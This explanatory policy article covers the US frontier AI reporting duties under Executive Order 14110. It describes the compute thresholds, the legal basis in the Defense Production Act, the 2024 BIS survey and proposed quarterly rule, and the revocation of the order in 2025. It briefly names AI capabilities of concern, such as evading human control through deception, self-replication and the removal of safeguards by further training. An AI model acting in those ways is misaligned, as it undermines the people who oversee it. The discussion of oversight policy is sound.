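# The US frontier AI reporting duties of Executive Order 14110: their design, the unfinished Commerce rule and their end under Executive Order 14148

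## What the 2023 order required, and the law behind it

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set up a reporting scheme for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models under development in the United States. The Commerce Department had to make AI developers tell the federal government about very large training runs, the security of the resulting models and the results of safety tests. It also had to make owners of very large computing clusters report those clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, ran one mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

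### Training runs, operations and clusters

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds data through it in small pieces called tokens (in text, a short word or part of a longer one), measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, so protecting them is a separate security concern.

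A training run is the process that produces those weights. In its proposed rule, BIS defined the term broadly to include the first long pass over the data and later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's behaviour (Federal Register, 2024).

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Each operation is one calculation, either on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers the computer stores in a form of scientific notation (a floating-point operation). Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. BIS proposed to count each such step as two operations, in line with industry practice. The order had no counting rule, and counting each step as one operation would have halved the total.

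A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips joined by a fast network so they can train one model together. A cluster is measured by its speed, in operations per second, while a training run is measured by the total number of operations it uses.

### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two sets of duties, which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out in section 4.2(a). One fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly trained models with dangerous abilities. These companies had to supply information on an ongoing basis about:

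- any training or development under way or planned, including the physical and digital protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training process;
- who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and what the company did to protect them;
- the model's results in red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws, together with whatever the company had done to meet safety objectives.

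Ownership and possession can come apart, for instance when a developer's weights sit on a cloud company's machines.

Companies were eventually to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards body, which had 270 days to write it. In the meantime, they had to report the results of any testing they had done on whether the model could do four things: make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; find software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them; use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and replicate or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not instruct companies to run tests, so a company that had done none on self-replication, for example, had no results to report on it.

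The duty to report clusters applied more widely, to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, whether or not they trained models themselves. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order did not list the cluster's tenants or purpose among the required disclosures. A cloud company that rented such a cluster to an AI developer would therefore have reported the cluster's location and capacity, and the government would have had to learn about the model from the developer.

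### Which models and clusters counted

Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model as one that met five conditions. It was "trained on broad data"; it generally used self-supervision, meaning that it learned by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without human labels; it contained "at least tens of billions of parameters"; it was "applicable across a wide range of contexts"; and it exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

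The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities. People who hold a model's weights can often remove such safeguards with a little further training.

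The trouble with this definition is that it turns on what a model can do, and nobody knows that for certain before training it. Yet the duty to report began at the planning stage. Section 4.2(b) dealt with the problem by using size as a stand-in. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define technical conditions for reportable models and clusters and update them regularly. Until then, interim thresholds applied:

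- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that describe DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

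The machines had to be "transitively connected", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them through other machines. The requirement that they be in the same data centre mattered more. A company with two data centres, each somewhat below 10^20 operations per second, had no cluster to report, even if it could train one model across both. The 2024 draft dropped the co-location requirement and changed the required network speed.

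The model threshold was loosely drafted. It covered "any model" above a set amount of computing power, with no mention of dangerous abilities. It also referred to a model that "was trained", although the reporting duty extended to planned runs. A developer would have had to forecast the size of a planned run to know whether it owed a report, which is not hard in practice because developers budget their computing power long before they start.

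### The arithmetic of the thresholds

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach it. The formula suits the first long pass over the data, but it omits the computation used to generate text during reinforcement learning, so it underestimates the total for models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning.

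The two main thresholds correspond to a training run of a few weeks. A cluster running at its theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent of peak, a plausible figure for a large run, the job would take about 29 days. At the same rate, training a biological model at its lower threshold would take only about 42 minutes.

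The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the chip and on numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. The table uses Nvidia's rated peak speeds without "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed.

| Nvidia chip | Precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
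|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | about 320,000 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 51,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | about 44,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | about 22,000 |

The order did not specify the numerical precision for calculating a cluster's computing capacity. An owner of 60,000 H100s could calculate 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and conclude that no report was due, but the same calculation at 8 bits would give 1.2 × 10^20 and require one. BIS's draft rule excluded sparsity from the calculation but did not specify the precision either.

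A developer could also cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the number in the table, would complete 10^26 operations in about 117 days. A hundred H100s would reach the 10^23 threshold for biological models in 29 days, so a well-funded university or a small company could reach it. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the general threshold of 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

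### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to demand information from private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives presidents influence over domestic industry for national defense. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the law's three current titles. Title I lets the president require companies to put government contracts first, and Title III provides loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705, which concerns information.

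Section 4.2(a) of the order invoked the DPA as a whole, and BIS named section 705 as the basis in its 2024 draft. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, is worded broadly. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require people to make reports and keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defense.

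The government can use this power only if a competent authority has first defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government is satisfied that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for frontier AI because a handful of private companies held the information.

The law lets companies keep their reports from the public. Officials may not publish or disclose information that a company asks to keep confidential, or that the president considers confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

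The same maximum penalties apply to anyone who wilfully fails to supply what the government has lawfully required. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000 to $10,000, which is less than the price of a single H100. The threat of prison is more serious. The government also has civil remedies. A federal court can order a person to obey a subpoena and punish refusal as contempt, and under section 706 it can order compliance with the Act more generally.

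The power belongs to the president, so BIS could use it only by delegation. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegated DPA powers to federal departments. By BIS's account, that order gave the information power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS. Before Biden's AI order, BIS already used section 705 to survey other industries about their production, finances and supply chains.

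It is less clear whether the power stretched as far as Biden took it. Counting the companies with large clusters looks much like an ordinary industrial survey, but requiring continuing reports on whether a model can replicate itself looks more like safety regulation. BIS argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models. The government therefore had to know how many companies could build them, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. BIS said the government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. This is a reasonable case for requiring reports on model security and test results, since an unreliable or stolen model is a problem for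 a military that relies on it. It is a weaker case for sending an open-ended list of safety questions to companies with no defense business.

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has done so for short periods. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date to 11 December 2026, and the bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a separate bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. Section 705, by its own wording, lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, which would keep the power to obtain information in force until December 2028 even if Congress let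 the rest lapse. But an editorial note in the U.S. Code ties the section's termination to the Act's general expiry clause, so the later date is open to argument.

### A duty to report, without a licence

Section 4.2(a) did not require a company to get permission to train or release a model. A developer that reported a planned training run could begin it the next day, since the order set no waiting period and no standard that the model had to meet. If red-team results showed that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer had to report them, but section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop the training or block the release. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act didn't either, though it let a court compel a company to hand over information. An official alarmed by a report would have had to persuade the company, find authority in another law, or go to Congress.

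Sections 4.2(c) and (d) told Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks, and to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. These duties had a different legal basis, which Biden described to Congress in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity dating from 2015.

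## The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reporting rule

BIS issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In the Federal Register, it described the recipients as companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It did not name them or say how many there were. A cloud provider that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own would not fit that description, so BIS may not have surveyed everyone who owed a report on a cluster.

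Officials described the survey more broadly than the order's thresholds suggested. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would have to inform the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported the same remarks more narrowly, as covering models trained with a significant amount of computing power. Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" reports on models and clusters.

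Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). As Boak noted, companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing different developers' results.

Little is publicly known about the companies' answers. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated in October 2024 that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. It named no companies and gave no results, which is unsurprising given section 705's confidentiality rules.

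Some of BIS's questions can be inferred from the changes requested by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 members, including AI developers. BIS appears to have asked about benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, the role of outside evaluators, and when a company would "pause" development or deployment. SIIA wanted room for longer answers. It argued that outside evaluators can seldom judge whether a model is fit for release, and that the right safeguards often matter more than a pause.

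### How the quarterly rule would have worked

BIS later called this exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Under BIS's existing regulations, a company had to report only after BIS sent it a questionnaire, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) pointed out. The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required companies to report without being asked.

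The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons". These were US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. The draft defined "company" broadly enough to take in universities and research centres. Such a person had to notify BIS on carrying out either of two activities, or planning to within six months:

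- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, joined by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a hypothetical developer, Tern Labs, had decided in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 August.

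- **15 April.** Tern's notice covers everything it plans up to 15 October, so the August run appears in it. The notice only has to identify the activity.
- **1 May.** BIS sends its questions. (The draft set no deadline for BIS to do this.) They must cover training plans and security, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. Tern has 30 calendar days, until 31 May.
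- **10 June.** BIS finds the answers incomplete. Tern has 14 days to resubmit, and another 14 each time BIS still finds gaps. If BIS merely wants something clarified, Tern has seven days and may ask for more.
- **15 July and 15 October.** Tern files again, first with the run still ahead and then with the run under way or finished.

If Tern then planned nothing else above the thresholds, it would have to send seven quarterly notices confirming that it had nothing to report. The first would be due on 15 January 2026 and the last on 15 July 2027. Tern could then stop until it had a new activity to report.

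The schedule gave BIS three and a half months' warning of this run, but the length of the warning depended on when Tern decided to do it. Had Tern decided on 20 July, five days after a filing date, its first notice would have been due on 15 October. A 29-day run starting on 1 August would have ended more than six weeks before that notice was due. Red-team results would have come later still. Even if BIS had sent its questions on 15 October, Tern would have had until 14 November to answer, and the rule did not stop it from releasing the model in the meantime.

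### What BIS changed from the order

The cluster definition changed most. BIS dropped the order's single-site condition and raised the required network speed from 100 gigabits per second to 300. A company could no longer avoid reporting just by splitting a cluster between two buildings if a fast enough network joined them. But the draft still referred to "data center networking", and an owner might have argued that this did not include a long-distance link between two cities.

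The higher speed narrowed the definition. Servers with Nvidia's A100 chips commonly used 200-gigabit links, and those with H100s used 400-gigabit links. If owners applied the threshold to each link, many older clusters would no longer have met the definition.

BIS also took biological models, which had a lower threshold, out of the rule and left them to a separate survey. Until BIS sent one, a laboratory could pass the lower threshold without having to notify BIS. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that supported the rule, showed in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* what was wrong with defining these models by their main kind of training data. One model might use 60 percent biological data, and a second only 40 percent but twice as much data overall. The second would be trained on a third more biological data, yet only the first would meet the test.

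Less conspicuously, the draft applied the 10^26 threshold to a training *run*, whereas the order had applied it to a model trained with more than that amount. Suppose a developer spends 0.7 × 10^26 operations on a first long pass over the data and 0.5 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning afterwards. The model has used 1.2 × 10^26, but whether any one run exceeded 10^26 depends on whether the two stages count as a single run. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that BIS's definition of a run was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. Adding up all the training that goes into a model would have been simpler.

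### BIS's estimates and the public comments

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. BIS had surveyed the industry eight months before, so it seems odd that the range included zero. It may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing the confidential survey answers. It also cited a public tally by the research group Epoch AI, rather than those answers, to support its statement that the threshold was above virtually every model in use.

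Trade groups disputed BIS's estimate of the hours required. Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time, which CCIA said "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a company would have to bring together infrastructure managers, modellers, red-teamers, lawyers, and the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. It treated 333 hours as BIS's maximum, although it is a minimum, since the same total divided among five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

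None of these groups offered its own estimate. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the rule, called the costs minimal compared with the cost of training a large model. Rough arithmetic supports this. If reporting actually took ten times the estimated 333 hours, at $200 an hour, a company would spend about $670,000 a year. Renting 25,000 H100s for 117 days, enough for one training run at the threshold, would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

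The comments divided most clearly over timing. SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber for one. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Groups concerned with AI risk thought that quarterly notices alone would miss too much:

- The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed that developers report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of finding them.
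- Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large training run, and in the two weeks before a release.
- MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested tying the frequency to the usual length of a large run.

The risk groups had the better case, because a yearly report could arrive after a company had planned, trained and released a model, too late to be of much use as a warning. The trade groups' complaint about repetition was fairer. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to describe the same cluster every quarter for as long as it kept running. BIS wrote in its introduction to the draft that a company with no changes could send a simple notice that nothing had changed, but it didn't put this in the text of the regulation.

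Another proposal was for BIS to hear from sources other than the companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to recommend a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a confidential channel for workers, who might disagree with their employer's account of a test or know that it was misleading. The draft had no such check, so although BIS could send back an incomplete answer, it had no obvious way to recognise one that was complete but false.

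The Future of Life Institute also asked for the raw results of red-team tests, because averages can hide important cases. In its example, a hundred biologists find that a model gives them, on average, 10 percent more help towards a biological weapon than other methods do, but ten of them might have got 20 percent more and another ten no extra help. The institute proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips to check companies' claims about hardware.

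The two camps largely agreed on data security. BIS planned to receive notices by email, and SIIA warned that anyone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message containing its password. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber all wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. IAPS, by contrast, wanted BIS to pass safety-critical information to other bodies and perhaps become a clearing house for it, which would have made the reports more useful but harder to protect.

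### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

BIS justified the proposed rule by citing the defense industry's growing dependence on these models. It said the reports could inform decisions the government might face, such as whether to stimulate model development or invest in countermeasures against a dangerous ability.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that the order stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broadly worded and that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from it. But the information must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, and the Act exists to secure goods and services for national defense. Presidents have mostly used it to address shortages of physical goods such as minerals, ventilators and weapons parts, and AI is not in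 short supply.

Mehra drew on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between an executive order and the aims of the statute behind it. Mehra also drew on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under that doctrine, courts hesitate to read a broad phrase as granting a power of great economic or political significance. Mehra thought courts might extend it to an order like Biden's.

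The best reply is that section 705 lets the government gather information, including through industry studies, and a study doesn't need a shortage to justify it. Eight days before the AI survey, BIS (2024) announced another survey under section 705, on how US companies obtained older kinds of computer chip, partly to reduce security risks from Chinese suppliers. That survey also concerned how far the country can trust a technology, not only how much of it factories can make.

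Several of the aims that Mehra criticised, such as labelling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, and Section 4.2 required no reports on either of these two. The major questions argument also looks weak against a rule that would have required information from at most 15 companies and given BIS no power to block a model.

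BIS could have made a stronger case. It quoted the Act's definition of "national defense" but left out the next sentence, which extends the term to "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that can find and exploit software flaws is directly relevant to the security of power grids and banks, even if no defense contractor ever uses it. The Center for AI Policy urged BIS to add critical infrastructure to its reasoning. It also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled whether BIS had the authority to require them.

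The objection still has some force, but the disagreement is narrower than the charge of overreach suggests. BIS says that some of its industrial surveys include "a few non-standard questions". The main purpose of the AI survey was to ask such questions, and it would have repeated them every quarter with no end date. A challenger would surely have quoted Buchanan's remark about safety before release, and the open-ended category of "other information" on safety would have been the easiest part to attack. Mehra thought that courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the president framed it as a defense against foreign adversaries.

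### Computing power as a trigger

The other main criticism was that computing power, the basis for the threshold, was a poor measure of risk. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a technology-policy think tank, accepted that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but argued that a very large model might be harmless while a smaller, better-designed one might be dangerous. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds that would change as models improved, and pointed to draft guidance from Commerce's own AI Safety Institute that judged models by their capabilities.

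Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, and supporters of the rule said much the same. Encode Justice called it "likely the best proxy for risk currently available" but wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year and move away from them as soon as it could. MIRI pointed to better algorithms and improvements made after the main training. If new methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027, an eighth of the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's outputs and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation.

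A performance threshold would bring back a problem that the order had avoided by using size. In April, Tern Labs knows how many chips it will use and for how many weeks, but not what the model will be able to do. A trigger based on test scores would apply only after training, and only if the company had run the right tests. Without a duty to test, the developer that tested least would have been the least likely to reach the threshold. SIIA, which opposed heavier reporting, acknowledged that benchmarks are imperfect and open to gaming. The number of operations is easier to check because it can be compared with the number of chips and how long they ran, although companies would have needed a common counting method. SIIA and CCIA both recommended the method proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers.

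The developer of a harmless weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify BIS and answer a set of questions, which is a tolerable burden for a false alarm. The capability assessment that the Center for Data Innovation wanted could have come with those questions. South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a compute threshold and a capability assessment in one test. According to BSA, a software trade group, Article 32 covers AI that has passed 10^26 operations of cumulative training, uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of widespread and significant harm. That test works for systems already in operation, but BIS wanted to know about planned runs, for which only the compute condition is easy to judge in advance.

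The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, whose informal contributors may not know who "owns" or "possesses" a model. This concern was mostly theoretical at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a group that can use tens of thousands of chips for months has lawyers to advise it. The question about possession would still have been awkward for a company that published its model's weights, since anyone might then hold a copy.

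Missed models are the more serious weakness. A false alarm means some paperwork for a company, but the government would have received no notice of a dangerous model below the threshold. The order guarded against this by setting a lower threshold for biological models and requiring regular updates to the technical conditions. BIS left biological models to another survey and wrote the 10^26 figure into the proposed regulation, so it would have had to amend the regulation each time it wanted to change the figure.

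## The revocation of January 2025 and the fate of the rule

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is one line, section 2(ggg), in Executive Order 14148's long list of rescinded Biden orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). A later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, put the number of documents rescinded that day at 78. The opening section of Executive Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and the regulation of business, but does not mention AI or give a reason for ending the reporting duties.

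### What the revocation ended and what it left

The revocation ended Section 4.2's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, along with the interim thresholds and the requirement that Commerce keep collecting reports.

Companies' duty to answer questions in 2024 came from the survey that BIS sent them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not directly from the order. Only a final rule would have required them to file every quarter. If the hypothetical developer Tern Labs had never received the survey, it would have owed the government no report on either 19 or 21 January 2025. If it had received the survey and left a question unanswered, the revocation would not by itself have cancelled the question, though BIS would no longer have had much reason to pursue an answer.

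The law behind the survey stayed in place, since only Congress can repeal the Defense Production Act. Trump could have revoked Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that delegates the Act's power to collect information to Commerce, but the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which he sent to Congress in March, does not list it among the revoked orders. Section 4(a) of Executive Order 14148 also preserves any authority that the law grants to a department.

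BIS cited the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110 as authority for its draft rule, as listed in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. Revoking Executive Order 14110 leaves the other two, which carry the power to demand information. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore send AI developers a new survey without a new executive order, as long as the Act is in force. But the Secretary is no longer required to do so, and is unlikely to choose to revive a programme that the president has just cancelled.

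Trump also reported in his letter to Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect". Biden's order had amended the 2015 order that declared this emergency, which was the legal basis for section 4.2's provisions on cloud providers. The basis for regulating those providers therefore survived as well.

### The reviews of Biden's AI policies

Executive Order 14148 required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later, Trump ordered a second review, limited to AI, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025).

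The president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser were responsible for the AI review. They had to identify any action under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so.

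These review procedures had little to act on in the case of the reporting duties. BIS had already run its survey, and the draft rule bound nobody, so no company needed an exemption. The only remaining decision was whether to withdraw the draft, which Executive Order 14179 did not mention. The only documents the order specifically required to be revised were two White House memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, with a deadline of 60 days. Neither review has produced a publicly known result concerning the survey or the draft rule.

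### The draft rule in Commerce's regulatory agendas

The best evidence of what happened to the rule comes from the Unified Agenda, a list of planned regulations that the government normally publishes in spring and fall. It groups rules by stage, and agencies can drop or delay the plans they list.

The rule was at the "Final Rule Stage" in the fall 2024 agenda, the Biden administration's last, according to the table in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule*. This meant that BIS planned to issue the final rule next. BIS did not finish it in the little over four months between proposing the rule and the inauguration.

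The spring 2025 agenda is harder to interpret. In September 2025, the table in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage". But the table covers proposed, final and completed actions and has headings only for the first two, so completed actions seem to have been listed with the final rules. The Unified Agenda counts a withdrawn rule as completed, so the entry could mean either that BIS still planned to issue the rule or that it had just abandoned it.

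The next agenda, described in the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, covers work planned from November 2025 to October 2026 and anything completed since the spring 2025 edition. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the agenda's trade rules as short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn, and did not list the AI reporting rule. This is only weak evidence that the agenda omits the rule, because the firm was writing for importers and exporters and may well have left out a rule about domestic reporting.

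If BIS withdrew the rule in time for the spring 2025 agenda, the rule would have appeared there once, as completed, and then dropped out in 2026. That would fit all three lists and the administration's policy, but the lists would look the same if the rule were still open and the law firm had left it out. Formal withdrawal therefore remains unconfirmed. Commerce's own entry under the draft's identifier, RIN 0694-AJ55, would settle the matter, as would a withdrawal notice in the Federal Register.

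Whether the draft rule is still open makes little practical difference. A proposed rule does not expire on a fixed date, so if the draft is still open, BIS could in principle finalise it. It would have to remove the reference to the revoked order and explain why estimates from 2024 still held, and a cautious agency would ask for comments again. If BIS has withdrawn the draft, it would have to start with a new proposal. In either case, BIS would not need a new rule to run a one-off survey.

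BIS seems to have sooner dropped its January 2024 proposal on cloud providers, which covered identity checks and reports on foreign customers. The fall 2024 table listed the rule at the final stage, but the spring 2025 table does not include it. Both tables are selections, so this is not proof either. The identity checks were based on an older executive order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and did not revoke.

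### The lapse and renewal of the Defense Production Act

Any new survey would depend on the Defense Production Act, most of which lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress let it expire on 30 September during a government shutdown, then revived it in the funding law that ended the shutdown, which Trump signed on 12 November (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Two more short extensions followed.

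| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026 (part of Public Law 119-37) | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The information power may not have lapsed with the rest, because section 705's two-year clause conflicts with the editorial note in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them, which supports the view that it lapsed. A company that received a BIS questionnaire in October 2025 could have argued that it was free to ignore it, and BIS would have had a reasonable reply. As far as is known, BIS had no AI survey under way at the time, so the government lost no information about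 training runs because of the gap.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act and its section 705 are in force, but the current extension has only six days left. The latest renewal passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire, but it was part of a bill to fund the whole government. A House committee approved a five-year extension in April that would, if enacted, end the series of short extensions.

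BIS has meanwhile continued to survey other industries, so the office that would run another AI survey is evidently still active. In November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense industry. Newsroom America categorized the announcement under the Defense Production Act.

### Which models had crossed the threshold

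Companies had probably trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations by the time Trump revoked the order, although it is often claimed that no model had crossed that threshold. Probably none of the models the public could use had crossed it.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, for anyone to estimate its training compute. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. For most other leading models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from the number of chips, the length of training and comparisons with similar models. These estimates can be off by a factor of three or more.

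| Model | Developer | Released | Epoch AI's estimate (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 to February 2024 | about 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

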